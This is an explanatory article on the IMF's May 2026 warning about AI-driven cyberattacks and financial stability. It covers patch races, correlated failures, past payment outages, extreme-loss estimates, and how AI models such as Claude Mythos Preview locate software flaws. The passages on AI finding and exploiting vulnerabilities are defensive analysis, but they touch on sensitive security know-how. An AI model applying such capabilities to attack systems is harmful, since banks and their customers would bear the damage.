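# The IMF's May 2026 View of AI as a Defensive Tool for Financial-Sector Cybersecurity

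## What did the IMF say in May 2026, and what is needed to follow it?

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is an organization of 191 countries that works to promote monetary cooperation and financial stability, which is the financial system's ability to keep making payments, taking deposits, lending and trading under stress. On May 7, 2026, it published a short blog post titled *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks*. The IMF begins by saying that artificial intelligence (AI) is changing how the financial system copes with software weaknesses and responds to incidents such as break-ins. It says AI also amplifies cyber threats, which can undermine financial stability when attackers' abilities outpace the defenses.

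Most of the text, like the title, concerns the second claim. About a hundred of its fewer than a thousand words discuss defense. Both claims involve a race between people who find a flaw in a program and people who have to repair it. The terms for describing that race are easiest to learn from the example of a single flaw.

### One flaw, from mistake to repair

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in the way somebody has set it up, that an attacker could use. For example, two hundred banks might use the same program to send each other files. If a programmer forgot to make it check the length of incoming file names, an overlong name could spill into neighboring memory, and an attacker who chose the name carefully could make a bank's computer run the attacker's commands. Such a flaw may remain in the program for a very long time without hurting anybody. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity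 in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), a longer IMF paper that followed the post, mentions a 27-year-old vulnerability that an AI model found in the networking code of the operating system OpenBSD.

Someone eventually finds the flaw in the file program. An honest researcher tells the company and keeps quiet until a fix is ready, while an attacker writes an exploit, a working method of using the flaw to break into or disrupt a system. Turning a flaw into an exploit used to take a lot of skill and time, so many known flaws never led to an attack.

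A flaw is a zero-day if an attacker exploits it on or before the day the company publicly discloses it, because defenders have had no days to repair it. People also use the term more loosely for any flaw that developers and users had been unaware of, whether or not anyone has attacked through it. The AFP news agency uses it this way in its story on the post, published in The Star as *IMF warns of 'inevitable' AI-powered threats to global financial system*. The IMF's staff use both senses. When Adrian and colleagues report that an AI model discovered thousands of severe zero-days, they mean previously unknown flaws, so the figure doesn't mean that thousands of attacks took place. Their chart of the "zero-day rate" counts only flaws that attackers exploited on or before the day of disclosure.

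The company now writes a patch (a change to the program that removes the flaw) and publishes it with a notice that attackers can also read.

Once the patch is available, each bank has to find out which of its machines run the program, try the patch on a test system in case it breaks something else, install it, and check that the hole has closed. This process is called remediation. A bank that takes three weeks to do this stays open to attack for three weeks after the patch comes out. Because two hundred banks run the same program, one exploit works against every bank that has not finished.

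### What the authors say about attack and defense

The IMF's May 2026 post says attackers have the advantage because "discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities can occur faster than patching and remediation." Advanced AI models widen the gap by cutting the time and cost of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, though the techniques are mostly old. The post calls this "machine speed", meaning attack or defense that software carries out faster than people can follow.

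Cyber risk concerns the IMF because banks rely on the same software, cloud services and payment networks. The IMF worries about correlated failures, in which one cause takes down many institutions at once. It also warns that attacks can spread between sectors, because finance shares its digital foundations with energy, telecommunications and public services, and that reliance on a few software platforms, cloud providers or AI models makes any single weakness more damaging. In May, the IMF still saw two limits on these risks. Few people had access to AI with advanced cyber abilities, and closed software built for the financial industry is harder to attack than open-source code, which anyone can read. The IMF expected both limits to weaken quickly.

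The IMF calls AI "a critical part of the solution" and says defenders who face attacks at machine speed must work at that speed too. It says financial institutions increasingly use AI tools to detect threats, prevent fraud, identify vulnerabilities and respond to incidents. In the invented case, identifying the vulnerability would mean that an AI system reads the file program's code and notices the missing check before an attacker does. Detection would come after a break-in, when the bank's server starts behaving oddly, and response would mean cutting that server off and restoring service. Fraud prevention is rather different, because a thief who tricks a customer into sending money may not need a software flaw.

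The IMF also says AI can help developers remove vulnerabilities while they are still writing a program, which is the earliest point in a flaw's life at which any of these uses applies. Had that happened here, the company would have corrected one line of code and two hundred banks would have had nothing to repair. The IMF ties this use most directly to the stability of the whole system, and the difference between one correction and two hundred repairs supports that link. This use does much less for the old code that banks already run.

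The IMF says defenders can't repair flaws as fast as they are discovered, yet none of the uses of AI it lists directly speeds up testing and installing patches inside a bank. Finding flaws sooner helps only to the extent that someone can then fix them. In the longer paper, Adrian and colleagues include patch prioritization, or deciding which repairs to make first, among the things AI can do for defenders. That helps a bank use its staff's time well, but the bank still needs enough staff time to make the repairs.

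The IMF says the benefits "will materialize only if institutions invest in integration, governance, and human oversight". In practice, a bank has to connect the tool to its own systems and records, decide who answers for what the tool does, and make sure people can check and overrule it. The IMF wants supervisors, the public authorities that oversee banks, to increasingly assess this work. It also lists more basic measures, such as disaster recovery, quality assurance and good cyber hygiene, the routine upkeep that keeps systems secure.

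The post has no figures on how many institutions use such tools or how well the tools work. In the longer paper, Adrian and colleagues say that their view of AI's growing role comes from surveillance and from engagement with financial institutions. Their view is therefore an informed impression from people who deal with banks and their supervisors for a living, which deserves some weight but is not a measurement.

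The rest of the post is about policy and puts less emphasis on AI tools. Because attackers will inevitably get through some defenses, the post recommends controls that stop a breach from spreading, quick recovery, and stress tests that cover cyber incidents. It also calls for closer international coordination, partly because emerging market and developing economies (EMDEs) often have fewer resources for defense and may attract attackers for that reason.

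### Two AI models in the post

The post came out a month after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, an event the IMF treated as a warning. This general AI model could find and exploit vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld it from the public and gave it only to selected users. The other model in the post is a restricted version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which OpenAI specialized for security work and offers to defenders under controlled access.

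The IMF contrasts the two models with the words "on the other hand". It uses Mythos to show how fast the risk is growing, and notes that even non-experts could use it to break into systems. It uses OpenAI's model to illustrate a strategy that assumes there will be more flaws and more attacks, and tries to equip many defenders quickly.

The contrast is too simple. Both companies restricted access, and from the first day Anthropic had a defensive program, Project Glasswing, which lets technology and financial firms use Mythos to find and fix weaknesses. The post doesn't mention this program. By the end of June, Adrian and colleagues were describing Glasswing as the defensive response to Mythos, and OpenAI's cyber models as having "broadly similar capabilities". So the companies differ mainly in how they presented their models, either of which could help an attacker or a defender, depending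 on who gets to use it.

### Who wrote it, and for whom they speak

Three IMF staff members wrote the post. An Arabic translation, Adrian, Gaidosch and Ravikumar (2026), *ارتفاع مخاطر الاستقرار المالي مع تغذية الذكاء الاصطناعي للهجمات السيبرانية*, lists their names and positions. Tobias Adrian is the IMF's Financial Counsellor and head of its Monetary and Capital Markets Department, where Tamas Gaidosch is a senior cybersecurity expert and Rangachary Ravikumar is a senior financial sector expert. Ravikumar came from the Reserve Bank of India, where, according to the IMF, he set up the group that examines banks' cybersecurity.

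The IMF's post is a blog post with no data or method section, though much of the press called it a report. AFP called it "a new report" and a "study", and the Pakistani business magazine Profit also called it a "new report" in *IMF warns AI-powered cyberattacks could threaten global financial stability* (2026). The IMF describes the blog as a forum for the views of staff and officials, and states that these views do not necessarily represent those of the IMF or its Executive Board, through which member countries run the organization. The post's most quotable sentence is that "IMF analysis suggests" extreme losses from cyber incidents could strain funding, raise doubts about solvency and disrupt markets, but it gives no numbers. That analysis is probably the chapter on cyber risk in the IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* of April 2024, which the longer paper also draws on.

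AFP's headline changed the meaning a little further by calling the threats themselves inevitable. The original text said that defenses "will inevitably be breached", and gave this as a reason to prepare for containment and recovery.

The post still carries some weight because Adrian runs the department that prepares the IMF's main assessments of financial stability. A view he signs in May has a fair chance of appearing in an official document by autumn, and this one did.

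### From April to October 2026

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos prompted the IMF's statements. Five days later, on April 12, Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, warned on American television that the world could not yet "protect the international monetary system against massive cyber risks" and that "time is not our friend on this one", according to CBS News' *IMF chief concerned about cybersecurity risks posed by Anthropic's AI model Mythos*. She asked for more attention to guardrails. Adrian was more balanced that month, saying in PYMNTS's *IMF Warns Governments to Keep Close Watch on AI Threats* that the technology is powerful and can serve good ends as well as bad ones. Banks had by then begun testing Mythos to strengthen their own defenses. The two claims of May 7 largely expand on Adrian's remark.

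The longer paper, IMF Note 2026/005, came out on June 30, with Marina Moretti and Mahvash Qureshi joining the three earlier authors. Its twenty pages add sources, a chart of how quickly attackers exploit flaws, and seven recommendations to national authorities, and they list five defensive functions of AI where the post lists four. The Note is the better text to cite for almost any point of substance, but it has hardly more official standing than the post. It carries a similar disclaimer that the views are the authors' and not necessarily those of the IMF, its Board or its management. Adrian and colleagues are also more cautious about defense in the Note. They write that AI-enabled defenses "may not fully offset these risks" because good data, integration and governance are unevenly spread across firms and countries.

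Writing alone on July 23, Adrian (2026) advised authorities in *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* to invest in defensive AI "within clear guardrails". He also warned them against favoring a small set of approved AI providers, because firms that all depend on the same few suppliers can fail together. That warning applies equally to defensive tools, since most banks would share another dependency if they guarded their networks with the same two or three models.

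The IMF's twice-yearly *Global Financial Stability Report* followed on October 13. In the accompanying blog post, *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) name cyberattacks as one of three rising risks, along with a fall in AI-related share prices and a sharper rise in government bond yields. They call cyber disruption a growing source of systemic risk, linking those words to the May 7 post, and give new figures on how little time software providers now have to patch. They address AI as a defensive tool in half a sentence, where they say that frontier models, the most capable general AI models of the day, could speed up both attacks and defenses. Their examples of stronger cyber defense are better incident reporting and resilience testing.

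The three risks in the October report need not threaten financial stability by themselves, but they can become systemic if vulnerabilities in financial markets amplify them, according to *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险*, a Xinhua report from Bangkok (耿 and 刘, 2026). "Vulnerabilities" here means economic weaknesses, such as heavy borrowing, not flaws in software.

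## When does offense outpacing defense become a financial stability concern?

Offense outpacing defense becomes a financial stability concern when many institutions lose an important service at the same time and can neither restore it nor work around it before customers and markets react. The IMF words this differently. Its condition is that attackers' abilities outpace the defenses, and it gives no date or numerical threshold. Taken alone, that condition is too broad, because attackers have been ahead of defenders at many companies without disrupting the financial system, but the rest of the May post narrows it.

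### The condition, step by step

Put in order, the IMF's argument has five steps. The order is a reconstruction, and the IMF states only three of the steps outright.

1. Attackers can find and exploit a flaw faster than its users can repair it. (Stated.)
2. The flaw sits in shared digital infrastructure, meaning the software, cloud services and payment or data networks that many institutions use in common. (Stated. The IMF adds that AI makes it likelier that attackers will discover and target flaws in widely used systems simultaneously.)
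3. Attackers break into many institutions before those institutions have repaired the flaw. (Inferred. The IMF says common software can create "simultaneous vulnerabilities across many institutions", but a vulnerable bank is not yet a breached one.)
4. The break-ins stop services that customers and markets need, and the stoppage lasts long enough to matter. (Inferred. The post has nothing on how long is too long.)
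5. Confidence falls, payments fail, banks run short of cash, and institutions dump assets at falling prices. (Stated, as effects that "could follow if multiple institutions are affected simultaneously".)

The IMF says each step "can" or "could" happen, but gives no probabilities. It leaves authorities with the open question of whether the financial system can absorb cyber incidents without destabilizing its core functions. In June, Adrian and colleagues recommended simulation exercises, partly to find out whether an operational shock could plausibly become systemic.

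There is decent evidence for step 2. In the cyber chapter of the IMF's April 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report*, Barbosa, Chen and colleagues found that more than half of the technology suppliers to the world's systemically important banks serve at least two such banks. The share is about 25 percent among suppliers to major asset managers and about 20 percent among suppliers to major insurers. But these counts don't distinguish suppliers whose failure would halt a bank, such as one that runs its ledger, from less critical ones, such as one that runs its meeting-room calendar.

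### What a shared flaw does to the odds

A small example shows why speed and sharing matter together. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not the IMF's.

Suppose forty banks run the same flawed program, and every unrepaired bank has the same chance of finishing its repair on any given day. The share still unrepaired t days after the patch comes out is then e^(-t/m), where m is the mean repair time in days. When an exploit appears on day 2, about 36 banks are still open to attack if the mean repair time is 20 days, compared with about 5 if it is one day.

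The gap grows if one also counts how long the banks stay open to attack. From day 2 onward, total exposure is 40 × m × e^(-2/m), or about 724 bank-days with the slow repair and about 5 with the fast one. Repairing twenty times faster therefore cuts the number of banks open to attack on day 2 by a factor of nearly seven, and total exposure from then on by a factor of more than 130.

Fast repair helps less against a zero-day. If the exploit exists before the patch does, all forty banks start out exposed, and working quickly only shortens that exposure.

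Real repair times are less evenly spread than the curve, with banks that have old systems clustered at the slow end. But if the flaw is in a cloud service that all forty banks rent, the provider can fix it once for everybody, so sharing sometimes speeds up defense too.

If each of the forty banks has its own flaw, and each flaw independently has a 5 percent chance of leading to a breach this year, the expected number of breaches is two. The expected number is also two if all forty banks share one flaw that has a 5 percent chance of leading to a breach at every one of them this year.

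| | Forty separate flaws | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected breaches | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that at least one bank is breached | 87% | 5% |
| Chance that ten or more are breached | about 1 in 48,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Chance that all forty are breached | practically zero | 1 in 20 |

An individual bank's risk manager would see no difference between the two worlds, since the bank faces a 5 percent risk either way. Someone responsible for the whole system would much prefer the first, even though it almost guarantees a breach somewhere, because if two banks are breached, the other thirty-eight can take over their customers' business.

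The second world assumes that no bank has repaired the weakness when the attack comes. If repairs took one day on average and the attack came on day 2, it would reach about five banks instead of forty. The race between attackers and repair crews can therefore matter for financial stability, because repair speed determines how many banks still share a weakness when someone exploits it.

### From a breach to a financial shock

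The post lists lost confidence, payment disruption, liquidity strain and fire sales as effects but does not explain them. The cases supporting them vary in quality.

A loss of confidence can make even a healthy bank run out of cash, because depositors who doubt that it can pay them rush to withdraw their money first. On June 27, 2014, customers of First Investment Bank, Bulgaria's largest domestic bank, withdrew about 10 percent of retail deposits after false emails and social media rumors about a cash shortage, according to Barbosa and colleagues. The run did not require anyone to break into the bank's systems. Most of the money withdrawn from a single troubled bank moves to another bank and stays in the system, but if forty banks are in trouble, depositors cannot tell which of them are sound and have no obvious safe place to move their money.

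A cyberattack can disrupt payments without causing a panic. In December 2023, an attack on Lesotho's national payment system kept the country's banks from making transactions with each other. At about the same time, ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's data until someone pays) hit Trellance, an American cloud provider, causing outages at 60 credit unions. The Trellance case is a small example of the correlated failure that the IMF fears, in which a problem at one supplier disrupts many institutions at once.

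A firm is under liquidity strain when it has assets but can't turn them into cash in time to pay what it owes. If it stops paying, other firms that were counting on that money may be unable to pay too. On November 8, 2023, a ransomware attack on the US arm of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC) stopped it from clearing trades in US government bonds. This disrupted the wider market, and failed bond deliveries rose. The case is probably the best evidence that a breach at one institution can disrupt a market that everybody uses, though the disruption was temporary.

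A fire sale happens when many holders have to sell the same assets at once, and the falling price forces still more of them to sell. There is no example of a cyberattack causing one, only evidence of conditions that could lead to one. In October 2026, Vamvakidis and Wu noted that pension funds and insurers hold more assets that are hard to sell and rely more heavily on the same asset managers, which raises the risk that they all sell together. They describe this as a general weakness in finance, not as a result of cyberattacks. A serious attack could set off such sales, as could many other events.

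### What the IMF's evidence on extreme losses can bear

The post's claim about extreme losses most likely rests on the chapter by Barbosa and colleagues, *Cyber Risk: A Growing Concern for Macrofinancial Stability*. They used a commercial database of more than 170,000 cyber events, both attacks and accidents, reported by about 90,000 companies. Its data come from news reports, government sources and breach notifications.

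Most recorded incidents cause small direct losses, with a median of about $0.4 million and three-quarters below $2.8 million. After an attack, a company's share price falls by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points on average, a drop too small to be clearly distinguished from chance. Any threat to financial stability would come from the rare, very large losses, which are hard to study because there are so few.

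The usual answer, which Barbosa and colleagues borrowed from engineering, is to study only the record-breakers. An engineer who has to decide how high to build a dike takes the highest flood of each year and ignores the rest. Barbosa and colleagues took the largest cyber loss in each country in each year, divided it by the average operating income of that country's firms, and fitted what statisticians call a generalized extreme value distribution:

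P(M ≤ x) = exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

M is the year's largest loss on that scale. μ sets where the typical worst loss lies, σ sets how widely the worst losses spread, and ξ sets how slowly the chance of ever larger losses falls. Both μ and σ can vary with the size of the country and the state of its telecommunications, among other things.

By this estimate, the worst loss in a median year rose from $58 million in 2017 to $141 million in 2021. The loss expected once in ten years was $2.5 billion in 2021, about eight times the average firm's operating income. For financial firms alone, the median-year loss was $152 million and the once-in-ten-years loss was $2.2 billion.

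A single incident could plausibly cost a firm billions, but these precise figures deserve little trust. The technical annex, the IMF's *Cyber Risk* (2024), draws on 6,949 losses from 13 countries, nearly all of them rich, but the method keeps only one loss per country per year, so the preferred version of the model rests on 46 observations. Its estimate of ξ is 1.32. When ξ is 1 or above, a distribution of this kind has too heavy a tail to have a finite average, so no sum of money can represent the expected worst loss. The annex also shows that the once-in-ten-years figure varies considerably from year to year, so its rise from $536 million in 2017 to $2.5 billion in 2021 is weak evidence of a trend.

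A bigger problem for the post's purposes is that the $2.5 billion is a loss to one firm. Barbosa and colleagues conclude that it could threaten the liquidity and solvency "of the affected firm", but they don't estimate the effects on anyone else. A small bank would not survive a loss of $2.2 billion, while JPMorgan Chase, which spends $15 billion a year on technology alone, could absorb it. The May post is mainly concerned with correlated failures, and the extreme-loss estimates have no bearing on how likely those are.

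The chapter's evidence on deposits bears more directly on systemic risk. Barbosa and colleagues compared US banks' deposits before a cyberattack with their deposits up to eight quarters afterward, using data from 2014 to 2022. At smaller banks, deposits fell by a total of about 5 percent after roughly six quarters. The effect across all banks was modest. A 5 percent decline over a year and a half is a nuisance for a bank but far short of a run, and they report that no significant "cyber run" had yet occurred.

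Their method also removes effects shared by all banks in the same quarter, so that a recession or a change in interest rates won't distort the result. This is sound practice for measuring what an attack does to one bank, but it means the 5 percent estimate can't be used to predict how depositors would behave if dozens of banks went down in the same week.

To study more severe cases, Barbosa and colleagues calculated what share of deposits each of 88 large banks around the world could lose before breaching a liquidity rule. The rule requires large banks to hold enough easily sold assets to cover the cash they would expect to lose in thirty days of stress. The calculation assumes that banks sell these assets to pay depositors. About 20 percent of the banks would fall short if a quarter of wholesale deposits (those of companies and other institutions) left, and about 60 percent would if a quarter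 of retail deposits left.

A bank below the requirement still has cash, and a quarter is two and a half times what the Bulgarian rumor caused. Still, the exercise shows that fire sales would begin with many large banks selling the same kinds of safe assets in the same month. The banks with thinner margins also tended to have lower cybersecurity ratings.

The chapter came out two years before Claude Mythos Preview, and its data end earlier still. It discusses AI mainly as a tool for improving phishing messages and making deepfakes, such as the faked video call that criminals used to take $26 million from a multinational company in January 2024. Its estimates don't cover AI that finds and exploits software flaws by itself. So when the post links "IMF analysis" to the new models, it combines estimates from past data with a conjecture that attacks will get faster. That may well be right, but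 nobody at the IMF has published an estimate of it.

### Two days when the payments stopped

Accidents give some idea of what happens when a shared service goes down. Adrian and colleagues cite two as proof that operational problems can spread to core markets. They are right, but it is just as useful to look at where the problems stopped.

Early on August 14, 2023, the Bank of England couldn't open the system in which British banks settle payments with each other, or CHAPS, the high-value payment service that runs on it. The Bank's *Real-Time Gross Settlement (RTGS) system and CHAPS Annual Report 2022/23* (2023) attributes the failure to a rare bug in a supplier's software, which had corrupted a database. The Bank keeps two sites so that one can replace the other, but the corruption was at both. Staff restored the database from a backup and found that it was corrupted too. An older backup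 worked, and CHAPS opened at 12:20, about six hours late.

The Independent reported that home buyers faced possible delays in completing their purchases that day, but there was little effect on the financial system. The Bank used a prepared workaround to get sterling into CLS, the international system for settling currency trades, where a delay could have held up other currencies. It also agreed with the operator of the British securities settlement system to settle trades there temporarily without money from the Bank's own system. The backlog had cleared by mid-afternoon. The Bank kept CHAPS open for an extra hour, and all of the day's 188,895 payments, worth £336 billion, went through.

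A worse disruption hit the euro area on February 27, 2025, when a hardware failure stopped two systems run by the European Central Bank (ECB). Banks pay each other through T2, and T2S settles securities trades. T2 alone moved about €1.9 trillion on an average day that year, according to the ECB's *TARGET Services Annual Report 2025*. Trouble began in T2S at 08:07 and in T2 at 10:15, and neither system could process anything for several hours, according to *On the treatment of settlement fails* (2025) by ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator.

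The ECB at first suspected the database, according to Business Day's *ECB's multi-trillion payments breakdown raises concerns in Europe* (2025). Brussels Signal's *New doubts over digital-euro plan after ECB outage* (2025) reports that the wrong diagnosis helped prolong the outage to most of a day. The broken hardware had several backups, but none took over, and an ECB official told Reuters that the bank was still working out why, according to TimesLIVE's *How Europe dodged a payment disaster in 10 hours of tech meltdown* (2025).

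The outage in the ECB's payment system delayed some wages, pensions and welfare payments, and Clearstream, a large German settlement house, was still affected on Friday, Daily Sabah reported. But the ECB had kept an emergency channel open for "very critical payments" and told banks to keep queuing the others, according to Metrobank Wealth Insights' *ECB fixes outage in multi-trillion-euro payment system*. The deadline for exchanging securities for cash moved from 16:00 to 22:00, according to The TRADE's *European trade settlement outage resolved after incident reverberates through market on Thursday*.

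Neither outage set off a bank run or a fire sale. In both, the ordinary backups failed because they shared something with the system they were protecting or didn't start, and the operator recovered by using a different route and extending the operating day. The IMF doesn't specify when an outage becomes a financial stability concern, but British authorities in effect do. Under a limit set by the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, critical payments must go through before the day ends. By that standard, the British outage was only a close call, while the European one came nearer to the kind of event the IMF has in mind.

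It is doubtful how far this carries over to an attack. Unlike a hardware fault, an attack could be timed for the end of a quarter. An attacker could also target the emergency channel first or deliberately corrupt the backups, which the British bug did by accident. Both central banks were also able to announce that no intruder was involved. After an attack, they would have to find out what the intruder had changed before anybody could trust the records, and the Bank of England insists on restoring the integrity of its data before it resumes operations. The two outages are therefore fairly good evidence that large financial systems can survive a day without their main payment system, but they don't show what would happen after four days with an intruder still inside.

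### The two buffers

In May, the IMF named limited access to advanced AI and the financial industry's closed software as two buffers. It expected both to erode quickly "as model training expands, capabilities diffuse, and leaks occur", and it warned against mistaking temporary containment for durable defense.

All three reasons concern access to the models and don't explain why closed software should become easier to attack. Adrian and colleagues gave a reason in June, when they wrote that advanced AI can find and exploit flaws in old or specialized code written in languages that few human attackers know. Such code had been protected partly because learning it wasn't worth a criminal's time. They still counted AI's more limited effectiveness against custom-built systems as a mitigating factor.

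The second buffer never gave much protection. A bank's closed payment program runs on an ordinary operating system alongside a lot of open-source code, so an attacker may not need to break the closed program itself. Closed software can also take longer to fix. Adrian and colleagues point out that institutions in emerging market and developing economies often depend on small vendors for custom applications, and that these vendors are slow to release patches. In the forty-bank example, such software makes an exploit less likely but increases m.

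### The weakest link

Step 4 is the weakest part of the argument. The first two steps have good support. The third, in which attackers get into many institutions before repair catches up, is the one AI changes most. Breaking into forty banks used to take roughly forty times the skilled labor of breaking into one, and software that can carry out most of an attack without supervision removes the need for much of that labor. But a break-in doesn't necessarily stop a service, or stop it for long. How long a stoppage lasts depends on fallbacks, clean backups and the people who run the recovery, and a faster exploit doesn't directly weaken any of these.

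The attacker's motive also affects the risk to financial stability. Most criminals want money, and a thief needs the payment system to work. The hackers who broke into Bangladesh Bank in 2016 used their access to send fraudulent transfer orders, and $81 million ended up in casinos. A hostile state might instead want to stop payments, and Barbosa and colleagues note that cyberattacks surged after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Ransomware gangs want money but get it by shutting down their victims' systems, so they may disrupt a market without planning to, as with ICBC.

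Offense can be ahead of defense without causing a systemic event, and it already has been. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread to many firms, some of them abroad, from an infected update to a single accounting program. In 2020 an update to a program from the American company SolarWinds exposed thousands of its customers to attack. Both attacks spread through shared software faster than anyone could repair it, yet Barbosa and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no cyber incident had been systemic. According to Vamvakidis and Wu, by October 2026 attackers were usually exploiting flaws before software providers had any real time to patch them, but they still described a major cyber incident as a possibility.

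This record is only partly reassuring. Barbosa and colleagues read it as a sign that security at financial firms "may have been commensurate with past threat levels". The point of the May post is that the threat level has changed, so a long run without a disaster is weak evidence that current security is adequate.

A country may also suffer a systemic event while its defenders are, on the whole, keeping up, if an attack disables a system that has no substitute. More than two years before Mythos, a single attack left Lesotho's banks unable to pay each other, and how quickly the average bank in the country installed patches had very little to do with it.

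## How does AI find software weaknesses before attackers do?

An AI model finds a weakness by reading a program's code, identifying where it might go wrong, and running the program to check. Human security researchers have long worked the same way. AI mainly makes the work cheaper, because a company can now run many copies of a model on one program at once.

### From a possible flaw to a patch

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic describe working on a copy of the program and its source code (the text that programmers write) that has no connection to the internet or other systems. They have the model rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only lists constants rates a 1, while a file that reads raw data from the internet might rate a 5. Separate copies of the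 model then start on the highest-rated files and are told little more than to find a vulnerability.

Each copy of the model reads its file, suggests a possible flaw and runs the program to test for it, as many times as it needs to. It then either states that it found nothing or writes a report with steps for reproducing the flaw. With the invented file program, the model would give the isolated copy of the program an overlong file name and check for damage to the neighboring memory.

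Running tests makes it possible to discard false findings. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had earlier asked models such as GPT-4 to look for flaws just by reading risky code, but they raised too many false alarms to be useful. False alarms are a burden because wrong reports are easy to generate but take a lot of time to answer. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), the reports became useful within a few months, once better models could write and run their own test cases. A standard tool called AddressSanitizer can automatically detect memory errors in these tests. Carlini and colleagues sent Mozilla 112 bugs that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found, and all of them were real.

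To rank the remaining findings, another copy of the model reads each report and filters out flaws that would affect almost nobody. Human reviewers then check the most severe findings. Outside contractors reviewed 198 reports for Anthropic and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of them.

Software maintainers tend to rate the flaws Claude finds as less severe than Claude does. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) looked at published findings that both had rated. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. Maintainers know how people use their software, so their ratings are probably the better guide, although maintainers may be reluctant to call a flaw in their own program critical.

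The model can also draft a patch. The patched program should withstand the input that exposed the flaw and still pass its ordinary tests. A patch that passes these checks blocks one known way of triggering the flaw, but there may be others. Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans a company's own code, gives each finding a severity rating, a confidence rating and a suggested fix. A person has to approve every patch, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

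This still takes a lot of human work. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, and more than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

### What older tools missed

Companies have long used two kinds of automated tools to look for software flaws. One kind, the rule-based scanner, compares code with a list of known bad patterns, such as a call to a function that programmers often misuse. It costs little to run and can check every change to a program, but it finds only flaws that someone has written a rule for. It tends to miss flaws that arise when code in two distant parts of a program interacts, even though each part is reasonable on its own.

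A fuzzer needs no such list because it feeds a program millions of random or slightly altered inputs and checks whether any of them crash it. This works very well on flaws that many inputs can trigger but poorly on those that need one rare combination.

The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, combined two mistakes in code that tracks which data another computer has received. The code, added in 1998, checked where a reported range of data ended but not where it began, which was usually harmless. The second mistake could crash the machine, but only if one number was both below a certain value and above a higher one. This could happen under the right conditions because computers store such numbers in a fixed amount of space, so very large ones wrap around like a car's odometer. A careful reviewer could reasonably conclude that it never would. Anyone able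 to connect to the machine could have crashed it, which matters because some organizations run their firewalls on OpenBSD.

Carlini and colleagues ran the model a thousand times on OpenBSD for less than $20,000 in total, and it produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

FFmpeg, a library for encoding and decoding video, had undergone even more testing. In 2003 a programmer used a particular number to mean "empty", which did no harm until somebody reorganized the code in 2010. From then on, a video frame cut into an extremely large number of pieces could contain a piece with that same number, causing the program to write outside its own memory. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching this, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Running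 the line reveals the flaw only if the input triggers it, and normal video frames never have nearly enough pieces. Carlini and colleagues thought the flaw would be hard to exploit, so finding it is better evidence of what the method can detect than of serious harm prevented.

Anthropic chose both examples to show off its model, so Mozilla's experience is useful partly because Mozilla doesn't sell one. The bugs Mozilla published include a 20-year-old flaw, a 15-year-old one, and a Firefox table-layout error that fuzzers had missed for years. Mozilla still uses fuzzing, and it built its AI system on top of its fuzzing equipment. Fuzzing and other older techniques found several dozen of the bugs it fixed in April.

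### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program to give selected defenders access to Mythos, began with twelve founding partners: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organizations.

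JPMorgan Chase was the only bank among the founders of Project Glasswing. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The announcement says the power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware industries had been poorly represented until then, but it does not name the new members. The technology firms among the founders may matter more to the financial system than JPMorgan Chase does, since thousands of banks run on their products.

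The program's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software by late May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed.

The other set covers open-source software that Anthropic scans itself, with Mythos and other Claude models. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for November 2, for flaws of every severity:

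| Stage | Number | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Found | 37,966 | Possible flaws proposed by the models, before any checking |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Findings that outside security firms have examined |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | Findings that those firms judged to be real |
| Reported | 5,087 | Findings sent to maintainers, 3,225 of them without outside review |
| Patched | 629 | Flaws for which maintainers have released a fix |

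The 37,966 findings are candidates, and most have had no outside review. The firms confirmed 94 percent of those they reviewed, but that rate may not hold for the rest, because Anthropic prioritizes the findings that look most severe. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the confirmed total also includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. The best measure of actual improvement is the 629 patches, which amount to about 12 percent of the findings reported and less than 2 percent of the candidates.

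Part of the shortfall exists because many reports are recent, and Anthropic usually gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw. But Anthropic said in May that checking, reporting and patching had become the bottleneck, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Many maintainers are volunteers. Companies can fix their own code more easily, and users of Claude Security patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the first three weeks after its release.

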